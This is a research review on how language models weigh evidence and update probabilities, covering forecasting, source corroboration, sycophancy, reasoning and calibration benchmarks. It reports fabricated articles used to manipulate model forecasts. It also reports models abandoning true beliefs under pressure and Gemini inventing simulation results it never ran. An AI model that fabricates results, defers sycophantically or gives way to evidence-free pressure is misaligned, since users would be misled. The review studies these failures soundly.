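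In one case, a system gave a 15% chance that the cryptocurrency company Tether would become insolvent in 2025. After it was shown five fabricated articles about missing reserves and regulators' findings, it gave 95%, a change of 20 decibans. Labelling the articles as coming from major news agencies or obscure websites did not change the average shift.

Despite its title, the study doesn't show how models treat corroboration, because it never compares copies with independent reports. Each fabricated article had its own angle, and a person who believed all five would also have changed their forecast a lot. The systems were also poor forecasters before the attack. Always answering 15%, the share of questions that turned out "yes", would have given a Brier score of 0.127, better than the systems' scores of 0.184 to 0.250.

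One remedy that did help was having a system make a separate forecast from each article and take the median. With one fabricated article, the average shift fell from 13 percentage points to 3. With five, it fell only from about 21 to 13, because the fabricated articles often outnumbered the real ones.

### Does knowing about the shared source help?

A model may fail to recognize that two reports come from the same study, or it may recognize this but fail to account for it when weighing the evidence. In *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026) used medical papers to test for these failures separately. One clinical trial often produces several papers, which may add useful detail but aren't evidence from separate trials. For example, the STRIVE trial of the migraine drug erenumab led to a main report and a later analysis, while ARISE was a separate trial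 of the same drug.

When asked which paper came from an independent study, GPT-5.5 answered correctly in all ten attempts on each of three medical topics. But in separate conversations, when asked to judge the combined evidence from a trial's main report and a later analysis of the same trial, it marked the later analysis as independent corroboration in all five attempts on each topic.

On each of two further topics, instructing the model to group papers by trial reduced this error from four in five attempts to none, and the model still gave credit to trials that were independent. Repeated attempts on one topic are not new cases, however, so the evidence for the contrast comes from three topics and the evidence for the instruction from two. *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) found a similar separation, in 500 scenarios with conflicting sources, between identifying a clue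 about a source and letting it influence a judgment.

If instructions can fix the problem, the obvious instruction is to count each source once, which is right for exact copies. But many related reports overlap only partly. For example, three reporters who interview the same witness share the witness's errors, but each may mishear something different, so the second and third reports still add a little evidence.

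Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (November 2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated exactly how much such reports add. In their 2,976 artificial problems, two sources each issued three reports, and each report was right 65% of the time. The correlation between the errors of reports from one source ranged from 0, where the reports share only the source's name and all three count in full, to 1, where they are copies. At 0.3, the second agreeing report is worth about half as much as the first, and the third about a sixth.

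The prompts stated every probability needed to compute the posterior. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each came within a tenth of a percentage point of the correct answer in all but one or two problems. GPT-6 Luna often ignored the reports and repeated the prior. Claude Haiku 5.5 consistently gave agreeing reports too much weight. Only Opus and Sol had a reasoning step, so the difference in performance could come from the models themselves, the reasoning step, or both.

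The researchers then told the models to use only the earliest report from each source. The table shows the effect on Haiku, with error measured as the average squared distance from the exact posterior.

| Correlation | Correct weight of three agreeing reports | Weight given by Haiku 5.5 | Error | Error when told to count once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.91 | 0.014 | 0.043 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 2.64 | 0.019 | 0.025 |
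| 0.6 | 1.27 | 2.18 | 0.022 | 0.013 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.91 | 0.031 | 0.001 |

The instruction nearly eliminated Haiku's error with exact copies but tripled its error when the reports were independent. Opus and Sol were already right, so the instruction could not help them. They followed it perfectly, and their error at a correlation of 0 rose from almost zero to 0.044. A gentler note said that copies add nothing but that different reports from one source may add something. It did almost no harm to any of these four models, but it helped Haiku with exact copies much less than the original instruction did.

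Opus and Sol's results show that current models can do the calculation when they are told the correlation. Newspapers don't state that correlation, so outside such artificial problems a system first has to detect the overlap. Metales and colleagues tested a program that does this before the model sees the evidence. It groups articles that look like copies and passes on one from each group. In a stream of real articles with inserted claims, this cut the share of false claims that phi4 accepted from about 60% to 9%, while its acceptance of true claims fell by 2.4 percentage points.

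Comparing wording caught none of the copies that a language model had rewritten, but checking whether a later article introduced any new names caught most of them. Neither method can identify separate outlets that agree to spread the same false story in their own words.

### A model's own answer and someone else's advice

A model's earlier answer can also act as a copied report. Seeing that answer again gives the model no new information about the question, so its confidence shouldn't change. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) tested whether the model's confidence changes anyway.

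Researchers asked Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, to choose between two latitudes for a city, and read its confidence from the token probabilities. A second prompt gave it advice from a fictional model with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. The advice agreed with Gemma's first answer, disagreed with it or was blank. The prompt either showed that first answer or replaced it with "xx". Hiding the first answer this way is impossible with people, because they can't forget it on request.

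Gemma changed its answer in 32.5% of trials when its first choice was hidden, but in only 13.1% when it was visible. When the advice was blank, displaying the first answer raised Gemma's confidence by about 21 percentage points, and Gemma never switched. But Gemma also overreacted to opposing advice. The figures given earlier, 2.58 times the correct movement for opposing advice and about 1.1 times for supporting advice, come from the trials with the first answer hidden. When the answer was visible, opposing advice still had twice the correct effect, after correcting for the confidence boost from displaying the answer.

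Suppose a model is 75% confident in its answer, and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees. The advice has a likelihood ratio of 7/3 against the answer, so the odds that the answer is correct should fall from 3 to 9/7, which is a probability of 56%. The model should therefore lower its confidence by 19 points but keep its answer.

- With the answer hidden, a drop 2.58 times as large takes the model to 27%, and it switches.
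- With the answer visible, a drop twice as large as the correct one takes away 37 points, but the boost gives back 21. The model ends at about 59% and keeps its answer.

In the second case, two large errors nearly cancel, so the model looks almost Bayesian. The study's averages show the same pattern, with confidence after opposing advice 30 points too low when the answer was hidden and about 9 points too high when it was visible.

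The clearest sign of overreaction was the response to worthless advice. On a question with two options, an adviser with 50% accuracy does no better than chance. A Bayesian should switch to the adviser's answer only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than their own confidence. When Gemma's own answer was hidden, it usually switched to the 50% adviser's answer unless its confidence was above 77%. For an adviser with 60% accuracy, the threshold was 92%.

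Gemma's response to advice was the reverse of human confirmation bias. Its tendency to keep its own answer came from having that answer in view, which isn't evidence. Kumaran and colleagues therefore call this tendency a choice-supportive bias and report finding no confirmation bias under these conditions. When the answer was visible, though, confidence was already so high that supporting advice had little room to raise it further. The greater room for confidence to fall than to rise explains little of the imbalance, because the shifts in the example above still give ratios of about 2.5 and 1.1 when measured in decibans.

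The boost disappeared when the prompt attributed the displayed answer to another model of similar size. This is backwards, because another model's answer may contain new information, while a model's own earlier answer only repeats information the model already had.

However, Gemma didn't simply copy the answer it was shown. On an easy task, picking the even one of two numbers, it changed 74.5% of the wrong answers that researchers displayed as its own, but only 8.8% of the right ones. GPT-4o also stuck to its answers when they were visible and overreacted to opposing advice. All the models in the study date from 2024 or early 2025.

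Gemma overreacted to opposition but hardly overweighted agreement. The overreaction may come from training that rewards answers people like, which can teach a model to defer, but a model that simply deferred would overweight agreement too.

### When the user has an opinion

Moving towards the user's view can be a rational response to evidence. If users are right about some kind of question 60% of the time, a user's opinion has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, so a model should give it some weight. A test that counts every such move as sycophancy will therefore overstate how sycophantic models are.

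*BASIL* deals with this by presenting the same opinion in two ways. The model first estimates a probability from the evidence alone. Then the prompt adds that a named stranger believes the outcome will happen, or that the user does ("I believe"). The stranger's opinion measures how far the model moves for any opinion, and the further movement for the user's opinion counts as sycophancy. The tasks were predicting how a conversation would end, judging whether an action was moral, and judging whether behaviour was acceptable in a given country. These are the average shifts, converted to decibans:

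| Model | Shift for a stranger's opinion | Further shift for the user's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.2 | 5.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.3 | 2.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

A shift of 5.1 decibans moves a model from even odds to 76%, and a shift of 0.3 moves it to 52%. The smallest Llama model shifted toward users' opinions but not strangers'. GPT-4o-mini shifted almost as much toward a stranger's opinion as toward a user's, so most of its shift was general deference, which a test without the stranger would have recorded as sycophancy.

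The comparison can overstate or understate sycophancy. A user may know more than a random stranger, for instance about local customs, which would make some extra movement toward the user's view reasonable. A user who mentions only one stranger's opinion may also seem to share it. The researchers expected this to produce some sycophancy too, which the method would count as ordinary deference.

They also checked whether the user's opinion moved models further from the posterior implied by the models' own priors and likelihoods. It increased the error of models whose estimates were already too high and usually reduced the error of those whose estimates were too low. This is mostly to be expected, since the opinion always pushed estimates upwards. A sycophantic model can therefore look more Bayesian than an independent one if it would otherwise have moved too little.

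Training Llama 3.2 1B on its own most coherent answers cut its extra shift for users from 5.1 decibans to 0.5, but its shift for strangers rose from −0.2 to 2.9. Much of the deference that had been specific to users now extended to strangers. Measuring only the gap between users and strangers would not have revealed this.

### Pressure without evidence

A user who repeats a claim adds no new evidence for it. Marvin Slepian and colleagues tested how seven models responded to false statements repeated over a long conversation, the University of Arizona reported in 2026. GPT-3.5 was the most likely to reaffirm the misinformation, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the least likely. Some models alternated between accepting and rejecting the same statement without receiving new evidence, which no rule of updating could justify. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 corrected all their errors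 when given a second chance.

All seven models were easier to mislead on obscure topics. That is sensible by itself, since someone who knows little about a subject should give more weight to what others say. The models' mistake is changing their views again each time the same statement is repeated. DeepSeek-R1 appeared the easiest to persuade, but mostly because it tended to answer sarcastically and the researchers couldn't reliably interpret those answers.

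A model should not abandon some claims just because a user disputes them. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tried to talk models out of five such claims: that the Earth is round, that evolution is true, that people landed on the Moon, that Madrid is the capital of Spain and that 2 + 2 = 4. They tested eight models in October 2025 and eight successors in February 2026, using a script of 20 challenges that contained no evidence about the claims. In the personal challenges, the user got the model to agree that they were friends, then made accepting the false claim a matter of trust. In the philosophical ones, the user got the model to concede that its convictions were statistical products of its training data, then argued that it couldn't be sure of anything.

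Every model gave way at some point. DeepSeek's reasoning model declared that the Earth is flat after an appeal to be vulnerable with the user. Some of the newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, resisted the personal appeals that had worked on their predecessors but eventually yielded to philosophical ones.

A model counted as giving way if it suspended judgment or endorsed the false claim even once in five runs. With 20 challenges per run, it had 100 opportunities to fail on each claim, and the study doesn't report how often it did. Some models also returned to the truth later in the conversation. The researchers told models not to treat the exchange as hypothetical, but a model may still have been playing along. Nobody tested people with the same script, and they might also say things they don't believe to end such a conversation.

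The models tended to keep their beliefs while they had a rebuttal and to give them up when they ran out. None of them kept a belief while admitting that they couldn't answer the argument against it. Bayes' rule often favours doing so, because clever arguments for false conclusions are easy to find. Suppose a model is 99.99% sure that the Earth is round, and it is twice as likely to meet a flat-Earth argument it can't answer if the Earth is flat as if it is round. After hearing one such argument, it should still be 99.98% sure that the Earth is round.

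## Do size, written reasoning and training make updating more rational?

The models discussed so far differ in size, age and training, and only some reason in writing before they answer, so comparing two of them rarely shows which difference mattered. Several recent studies vary one of these factors at a time. Their results depend heavily on whether a problem states the likelihoods or the model has to estimate them.

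With the bags of chips, the mix in each bag gives the probability of drawing a red chip, and the rest is arithmetic. Now suppose a company's chief executive resigns without explanation, and someone wants to know whether the company will be insolvent within a year. Records might give a prior of 2%, but nobody states how often executives resign like this at companies that are about to fail, or at companies that aren't. A model that estimates 30% for failing companies and 5% for the others has a likelihood ratio of 6 and should answer 11%. If it estimates 15% for the others instead, the ratio is 2 and it should answer 4%. Both answers follow Bayes' rule, so better arithmetic can't show which is right.

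### What does size improve?

Larger models updated more coherently in the token-probability test by Imran and colleagues, but all of them still updated too little. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) examined how models use what they infer. It tested seven Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models from 2024, with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The models received evidence one piece at a time and answered multiple-choice questions along the way. The researchers read the answers from token probabilities, so the models could not reason first.

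In one task, the prompt described four types of film viewer by their average rating for each film. The model then received 50 ratings from one viewer, with labels in place of the film titles. It had to identify the viewer's type and predict how they would rate another film. The table shows the percentage of probability that would have to move between answers for the model's probabilities to match the exact posterior.

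| Model | Distance for the viewer's type | Distance for the next rating |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 61 | 28 |
| Qwen 3B | 61 | 37 |
| Qwen 7B | 56 | 50 |
| Llama 8B | 62 | 40 |
| Qwen 14B | 51 | 57 |
| Qwen 32B | 47 | 66 |
| Llama 70B | 45 | 53 |

The larger models were better at identifying the type, but their predicted ratings were further from the correct ones. The second result is less bad than it looks, because the reference used each type's full spread of ratings, while the models saw only averages. An average of 3.6 stars doesn't reveal whether nearly everyone gives a film three or four stars or whether opinions are divided. If the reference is spread out, a model that puts almost all its probability on four stars will be far from it, while a small model that can't predict the rating and spreads its probability widely may be closer by luck.

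There is better evidence that the models made poor use of what they had inferred. When the researchers' question about the rating included the type that a model considered most probable, some models' predictions improved, though modestly and unevenly. A model already using its own inference would have gained little from the reminder.

A medical task produced a similar split. Each simulated patient described their symptoms accurately, exaggerated them, played them down or insisted on a diagnosis found online. By the middle of the conversation, the strongest models assigned about 80% probability to the patient's true style, but their errors in judging urgency stayed roughly the same as they learned of more symptoms. Even when patients reported accurately, the models misjudged between 54% and 95% of the "urgent" cases, often calling them emergencies.

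Samanta and colleagues also report that larger models overreacted to coin tosses, giving probabilities closer to 0% or 100% than the evidence justified, while smaller models stayed too close to 50%. But the prompt asked the models to predict the next toss. If a coin has landed heads three times out of four, heads is the better guess every time. A model that picks the better guess will give "heads" a token probability near 100% without treating the coin as certain to land heads.

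### Reasoning and code when the numbers are stated

Filbry and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by running the same models with written reasoning switched on and off. Their ProteinWorld problems include every probability needed to work out which fictional protein a sample contains. In the easier version, a formula gives the exact posterior.

One small example has four equally likely proteins and a measurement of −1.47. For the protein Xylocorein, this measurement follows a bell curve with an average of −0.78 and a variance of 0.43. For Nebulase, the average is 0.94 and the variance 0.81. The heights of the two curves at −1.47 are the likelihoods:

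0.354 / 0.012 ≈ 29

The measurement practically rules out the other two proteins, so the probability of Xylocorein is 97%. The measurement is almost exactly as strong as the evidence from eight red chips and four blue ones, for which most people answer 70% or 80%. Without reasoning, Google's Gemma 4 31B answered 64%, which gives a c of 0.17. With reasoning, it wrote out the calculation for each protein and got the right answer to three decimal places.

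Without reasoning, the newer models often identified the most probable protein but gave it too much or too little probability, so not every error was an underreaction. The older models did no better than guessing. With reasoning, all three models that could use it (two versions of Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6-35B) stayed close to the exact posterior however many experiments they had seen. Their remaining errors were arithmetic mistakes and answers that were cut off. The models also spent thousands of tokens rechecking correct answers, which would use a lot of compute in a system that updates its beliefs constantly.

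Better updating also led to better experiments. Filbry and colleagues compared each model with a program that chose its own experiments and applied Bayes' rule to the results. Without reasoning, every model's final probability for the true protein was at least 30 percentage points lower than the program's. With reasoning, Gemma 4 31B matched the program.

In the harder version, the proteins' attributes affect each other in complicated ways and no formula gives the likelihoods. The usual solution is to simulate many samples of each protein and average the probability of the observed results. The table shows what Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model from 2025, answered for one such problem.

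| Protein | Correct | Reasoning only | Reasoning, told not to simulate | Reasoning and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 36% | 10% | 55% | 37% |
| Glycorectin | 22% | 1% | 45% | 21% |
| Luminase | 16% | 4% | 0% | 15% |
| Somatoplexin | 26% | 85% | 0% | 27% |

With reasoning only, Gemini correctly decided that it needed a simulation. It had no way to run one, so it described running one and made up the results. An instruction not to simulate stopped this, but Gemini then used rough approximations that ruled out two proteins with a combined probability of 42%. That is a serious mistake in a long investigation, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior, and no later evidence can raise a probability of zero. Once Gemini could run Python, it wrote a correct simulation, and its answers differed from the reference by about as much as random sampling would explain. (Gemma 4 31B noticed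 that it couldn't run code and didn't invent any results.)

The other test was the game of 20 Questions, in which a model tries to identify one of 40 animals by asking yes-or-no questions. The game doesn't supply the probability that a given animal "swims" or "lives in groups", so the researchers asked the model to estimate it and combined its answers into a reference posterior. Reasoning brought all three models much closer to this reference, and Gemma 4 31B was mostly consistent with it for up to ten questions. However, this comparison tests only whether a model's beliefs match its own probability estimates, and facts about animals are far easier to judge than the meaning of an executive's resignation.

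Reasoning doesn't guarantee good updating even when a problem states every rule, as GPT-5-mini's large bias in *DERELAB* showed.

### Consistent in one conversation, inconsistent across several

Before testing how models update, Filbry and colleagues checked whether their probabilities made sense together. They used questions from ForecastBench, a collection of forecasting questions about real events, to test three rules:

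- The probabilities that something will and won't happen must add up to 100%.
- A narrower event can't be more probable than a broader one that includes it.
- Two wordings of the same event must get the same probability.

These are some of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers when each question came in a separate conversation:

| Event | Probability | Related event | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| China blockades or quarantines Taiwan before September 1, 2026 | 35% | China does not | 88% |
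| Russia controls at least 70% of Donbass at the end of October 2026 | 60% | Russia controls at least 75% of it | 80% |
| Direct conflict between India and Pakistan kills at least 1,000 people before 2027 | 3% | The death toll reaches four figures | 10% |

A bookmaker could sell Gemini both Taiwan tickets for $1.23 and would have to pay back exactly $1.

The researchers tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen2.5-32B on ten sets of questions for each rule. When they asked the questions in separate conversations, the answers broke the rule in more than half the sets for almost every combination of model and rule. Asking the questions in a single conversation sharply reduced violations for all three models, to 10% of the sets for Gemini and one set in 30 for Gemma.

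The rate is high partly because the test was strict. A difference of one percentage point counted as a violation, and the models ran at a setting that makes their answers vary, so they might have given different numbers to the same question asked twice. One pair of questions also wasn't equivalent. It asked whether courts would "block" restrictions on postal voting and whether they would "strike down" the restrictions, but a court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down. Qwen's answers of 70% for blocking and 60% for striking down could therefore be coherent. This distinction doesn't explain the answers from Gemini and Gemma, which gave striking down a higher probability than blocking.

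The low rate also calls for caution, because a model that gave 35% to a blockade earlier in the same conversation can subtract that from 100 to get the probability of no blockade. So the models can apply the rules of probability when their earlier answers are in front of them, but those answers don't come from one stable set of beliefs that carries over between conversations.

Filbry and colleagues suggest that AI systems for research should keep an explicit record of their probabilities. The record would help the systems stay consistent, and people could inspect it. But it might also preserve mistakes, since Kumaran and colleagues found that a model became more confident in its earlier answer just from seeing it.

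### Drawing conclusions and choosing evidence

The button game used by Guiomar and colleagues shows whether a player loses by collecting poor evidence or by drawing the wrong conclusion from the evidence they have. One of four buttons is biased towards red, and the player tries to find it. In each round, up to three buttons are covered and the player presses one of the rest. A perfect player names the biased button in 67.8% of games.

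To separate the two kinds of loss, the researchers took the evidence each player had collected and calculated how often a perfect reasoner would have won with it. If that figure is 63%, the player's choice of buttons lowered the win rate by about 5 percentage points. If the player won 60% of the time, the player's conclusions lowered it by another 3.

Fifty people played, 46 of whom completed all 100 games. People won about 61% of the time, roughly as often as the best model, GPT-5 mini, but they lost points in a different way:

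| Players | Points lost by choosing buttons | Points lost by drawing conclusions |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1.5 | 5.8 |
| Models with extended reasoning (average) | 5.1 | 2.9 |

Across eight models, raising the reasoning effort from low to high cut the loss from conclusions by 10.9 points and the loss from choosing buttons by 3.0. The loss from conclusions was larger to begin with, but the figures imply that it also fell by a larger proportion, about four fifths compared with a little over a third.

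The best strategy is to press whichever available button is most likely to be the biased one. People followed this strategy more closely than the reasoning models did, especially when their favourite button was covered. Too little reasoning doesn't seem to be the cause, since OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b wrote roughly 8,000 to 12,000 tokens when choosing buttons and 2,000 to 5,000 when drawing its conclusion. Similarly, in Wason's number game, reasoning helped the Qwen models find the rule even though they proposed fewer triples that could contradict their guesses.

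Brief reasoning may help models much less than extended reasoning does. Models that used extended reasoning won 15-round games 40 percentage points more often than two-round games. The gain was about 11 points for models that wrote at most 500 tokens before answering, and about 3 points for models that answered at once. These groups contain different models, though, so the length of the reasoning may not be the only cause of the differences.

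Training models to imitate people didn't help. In the study, the Centaur models (versions of Llama trained on people's choices in psychology experiments) performed close to chance.

### Learning from a teacher that makes mistakes

Another approach is to train a model to imitate a Bayesian. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) does this with a flight recommendation task. In each of five rounds, the model sees three flights with different departure times, durations, numbers of stops and prices. It recommends one, then learns which the user wanted. Each simulated user has one of 624 possible sets of tastes, which stays fixed across rounds.

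The researchers wrote a program, the Bayesian Assistant, that starts by treating all 624 combinations as equally likely. After each choice the user makes, it drops the combinations that would have led to a different choice. If a user takes a slow $100 flight over a fast $750 one, for example, the program can rule out combinations in which the user cares only about speed. It then recommends the flight with the highest expected value across the remaining combinations. It picks the right flight 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five.

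Random guessing would be right 33% of the time. People who played the assistant for 48 of the simulated users improved from 39% after one round to 47% after five. Most untrained models improved only slightly. GPT-4.1 Mini went from 40% to 42%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro from 45% to 51%. Llama 3 70B did best, going from 45% to 58%.

Qiu and colleagues then trained three smaller models on example recommendations. In one version, the examples came from a perfect teacher that always knew what the user wanted. In the other, they came from the Bayesian Assistant, including its mistakes. The table shows the percentage of correct recommendations. The models had trained only on flights. The hotel and shopping results are from the last round.

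| Model | Teacher | Flights, one round | Flights, five rounds | Hotels | Online shopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | none | 37 | 37 | 37 | 54 |
| | perfect | 50 | 61 | 53 | 61 |
| | Bayesian | 57 | 76 | 66 | 73 |
| Llama 3 8B | none | 36 | 38 | 41 | 59 |
| | perfect | 48 | 62 | 56 | 63 |
| | Bayesian | 57 | 75 | 65 | 70 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | none | 37 | 37 | 36 | 43 |
| | perfect | 43 | 53 | 48 | 66 |
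| | Bayesian | 55 | 68 | 59 | 69 |

The Bayesian Assistant was the better teacher even though it made mistakes. Its recommendations always follow from the user's choices so far, which gives the model a method it can learn. The perfect teacher names the right flight even at the start of a conversation, when the model has no evidence of what the user wants, so the model has to imitate answers it couldn't have worked out.

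The transfer to shopping is impressive, because the products were real and had long descriptions. Still, all three tasks involve inferring one person's tastes from a series of choices. The simulated flight users never made mistakes, so each choice ruled out some possibilities. The training therefore taught the models to eliminate possibilities, and it's unclear whether this would help them judge how much weight to give a doubtful report.

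The researchers also collected choices from 500 real people. On this data, the untrained models did well after one round but then failed to improve. According to Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, untrained models often assume that everyone wants the cheapest option. That is a bad assumption about the simulated users, who were as likely to prefer expensive flights as cheap ones. It is a reasonable prior for real travellers, but the models failed to revise it.

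The models trained by the Bayesian Assistant kept improving with real people and outperformed the Assistant. Unlike the simulated users, real people don't always choose according to the preferences they state. The Assistant's exact calculation wrongly assumed that they do, so it did worse than the models' approximate one, which tolerated some inconsistency.

Tsvilodub and colleagues later examined what this training had changed inside Gemma 2 9B. The model agreed with the Bayesian Assistant's recommendations 84% of the time after training by the Assistant, and 69% after training by the perfect teacher. The researchers used probes to read each model's beliefs about the user, then had a program choose the best flight given those beliefs. Agreement rose to 86% for the Bayesian-trained model and 78% for the other. The Bayesian-trained model therefore used its beliefs almost fully, and most of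 its remaining errors came from the beliefs themselves. The other model had worse beliefs and also made less use of them.

Changing the order of the user's earlier choices did not significantly change either trained model's accuracy. This hints that training can reduce order effects, at least on the task it covers. The same limit applied when Gao and colleagues trained a model to stop overreacting to a series of numbers.

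### When the model has to judge the likelihoods

In open-ended cases, there may be no agreed answer to compare with a model's judgement. Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026), in *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, wrote 210 everyday inferences with conclusions that were more or less likely but not certain, and had 25 to 30 people rate each one. People's ratings varied, and eight reasoning models failed to reproduce their distribution. Asking one model many times is therefore a poor way to find out how much people disagree. The mismatch doesn't prove that the models judged badly, since the people weren't necessarily right.

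Some systems divide the work between a language model and a program. Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *BIRD*, had a language model list the factors that affect an outcome and supply rough probabilities, which a separate statistical model then combined. They report estimates 30% better than those the language models gave directly. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, a program uses a model's ratings of how typical the evidence looks in place of likelihoods. If the ratings are wrong, the program's answer will be wrong even though it combines them correctly.

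Having a program do the arithmetic matters less than it used to. Filbry and colleagues rebuilt BED-LLM, a recent system for playing 20 Questions. In this system, a model suggests possible animals and questions, and judges how probable a "yes" would be for each animal. A program then turns these judgements into beliefs and calculates how informative each question would be. They compared this system with a single prompt that told a reasoning model to do the whole procedure itself. The three reasoning models they tested with this prompt identified the animal about as often as the rebuilt system did, and sometimes more often. The comparison doesn't show whether the models' probabilities were right along the way, so a program may still be worthwhile where the exact numbers matter.

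### Which remedy fits which problem?

Prompting alone has had mixed results. On the flight task, Qiu and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from telling models to think step by step, presenting the flights as plain numbers or extending the conversation to 30 rounds. Those models had not been trained to reason at length, so the study doesn't show how reasoning models would do. Asking a model to rate the user's preferences from 1 to 5, then having a program choose the flight, generally worked better than asking the model to recommend one.

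General advice, such as telling a model to be a rational investor, did little in the forecasting experiments. Specific instructions, such as grouping papers by clinical trial or trying an opposite triple, helped when they addressed the mistake the model was making. But telling a model to count each source only once made the results worse when the reports were independent, so the user has to know in advance which mistake the model will make.

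| Problem | What helps | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong arithmetic with stated probabilities | Written reasoning, in models trained for it | Slow and expensive |
| Likelihoods that no formula gives | Running code | The problem must still specify how the evidence arises |
| Contradictory answers in separate conversations | Showing the model its earlier probabilities | May preserve an early mistake |
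| Failure to learn from someone's choices | Training on a Bayesian's recommendations | Tested only on choices between products |
| Poor choice of evidence | Instructions to look for counterexamples, and to a lesser extent reasoning | Models still choose worse than people in the button game |
| Badly judged likelihoods | Comparison with what actually happened | Needs many cases with known outcomes |

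The last problem is the hardest to fix. More reasoning may help a model remember relevant cases or notice an alternative explanation, but if the model has never learned anything about how often executives resign before a company fails, it can't work out that rate by reasoning. Training on forecasts that researchers have scored against real outcomes addresses this lack of knowledge more directly, and there is some evidence on how well it works in biology.

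## Can models be trusted to weigh evidence in research?

In October 2026, Edison Scientific, a company that builds AI systems for research, published a study of how well models weigh real biological results. The paper, *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, introduces EDB-Bio, a collection of 96,000 hypotheses that laboratories and population studies have already tested. They come from three fields of biology and ask:

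- whether a drug raises or lowers the activity of a gene in a line of cancer cells
- whether a line of cancer cells needs a gene in order to grow
- whether a genetic variant shifts a human trait in a stated direction

The researchers withheld the result that decides the hypothesis, gave the model up to 16 other results, and asked for the probability that the hypothesis is true. For some hypotheses, they asked in separate prompts with no results, one result, two results, and so on, to measure how much each result changed the model's answer.

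One hypothesis is that the cancer drug encorafenib raises the activity of the gene LINC00342 in a line of stomach cells. It comes with six results. The drug lowered the gene's activity in some lung cells and raised it by a similar amount in some skin cells. A different drug had no clear effect on the gene in the stomach cells, and the other three results concern unrelated drugs and cells. The hypothesis turned out to be true, but nobody could have been sure from this evidence. A single case can't show whether a model's probability was sensible, so the researchers scored each model on 6,000 hypotheses kept out of training.

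### Good rankings, bad probabilities

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol ranked the hypotheses fairly well when the researchers queried them in July 2026 with reasoning set to high. In pairs of one true and one false hypothesis from the same field, Opus 5 gave the true one the higher probability 75% of the time, and GPT-5.6-Sol did so 74% of the time. This measure is called AUROC, and guessing would score 50%.

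Their probabilities were much less useful. Opus 5 had a Brier score of 0.277 and GPT-5.6-Sol 0.288, both worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always answering 50%.

To find out how a model can rank well and still score so badly, the researchers corrected each model's probabilities with two numbers, one that scales its log-odds and one that shifts them. They fitted both numbers on half the hypotheses in a field and applied them to the other half, then swapped the halves. In the table, Qwen3 is the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B, and the Ibis0 models are versions of it that the researchers trained on EDB-Bio.

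| Model | AUROC | Brier score | Brier score after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, no reasoning | 0.66 | 0.334 | 0.232 |
| Qwen3, with reasoning | 0.70 | 0.297 | 0.215 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.74 | 0.288 | 0.206 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.75 | 0.277 | 0.200 |
| Ibis0, with reasoning | 0.73 | 0.207 | 0.206 |
| Ibis0, no reasoning | 0.77 | 0.193 | 0.192 |
| Ibis0 classifier | 0.82 | 0.177 | 0.171 |

The correction hardly changes the rankings, but it shrinks the gap between Opus 5 and the best trained model from 0.100 to 0.029. Opus 5's estimates distinguished likely hypotheses from unlikely ones fairly well, but they were on the wrong scale.

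### Is a 50% base rate fair?

The untrained models' probabilities were mostly too low, but this doesn't necessarily mean they reasoned badly. The researchers chose the hypotheses so that half were true, whereas in the underlying data only about 9% of the drug measurements show a significant change, and cells depend on the gene in about 10% of the valid pairs of gene and cell line. The standard prompts didn't mention this balancing, so a biologist who knew the field but nothing about the test would also start low.

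Starting from prior odds of 1 to 10 instead of 1 to 1 lowers the final odds by 10 decibans, even if the reasoner then weighs the evidence perfectly. When the evidence warrants an answer of 71% in the balanced collection, a perfect reasoner who started from 1 to 10 would answer 20%.

Opus 5's scores by field fit this explanation. It did worse than a constant guess of 50% in the two fields where positive results are rare, scoring 0.338 on drugs and 0.292 on gene dependency. It scored 0.202 on genetic variants, where the hypotheses come from a catalogue of mostly positive findings.

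Telling models to start from a prior of 50% improved calibration only modestly and made the rankings worse. If a wrong prior had been the only problem, the instruction should have fixed most of it.

The same objection applies to Ibis0, which learned from a world where half of all hypotheses are true. For someone screening hypotheses of which 9% are true, an answer of 70% from a perfectly calibrated Ibis0 would correspond to a probability of about 19%. In most research, the share of true hypotheses probably lies between 9% and 50%, since scientists choose hypotheses they think have a chance.

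### How far should one result move a model?

The calibration slope is a better test of updating because it compares updates that started from similar probabilities. The researchers grouped each model's updates by size and checked how often the hypotheses in each group turned out to be true. If a model raises its belief in a hypothesis by 10 decibans, the odds that the hypothesis is true should be ten times as high as for one that started at a similar probability and barely moved.

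Every model had a slope below 1, so they all overreacted on average. The slopes ranged from 0.13 for Qwen3 without reasoning to 0.89 for Ibis0 without reasoning, with Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol in between. If Qwen3 without reasoning reads a result and goes from 50% to 91%, a move of 10 decibans, the outcomes justify a move of only 1.3 decibans, to about 57%.

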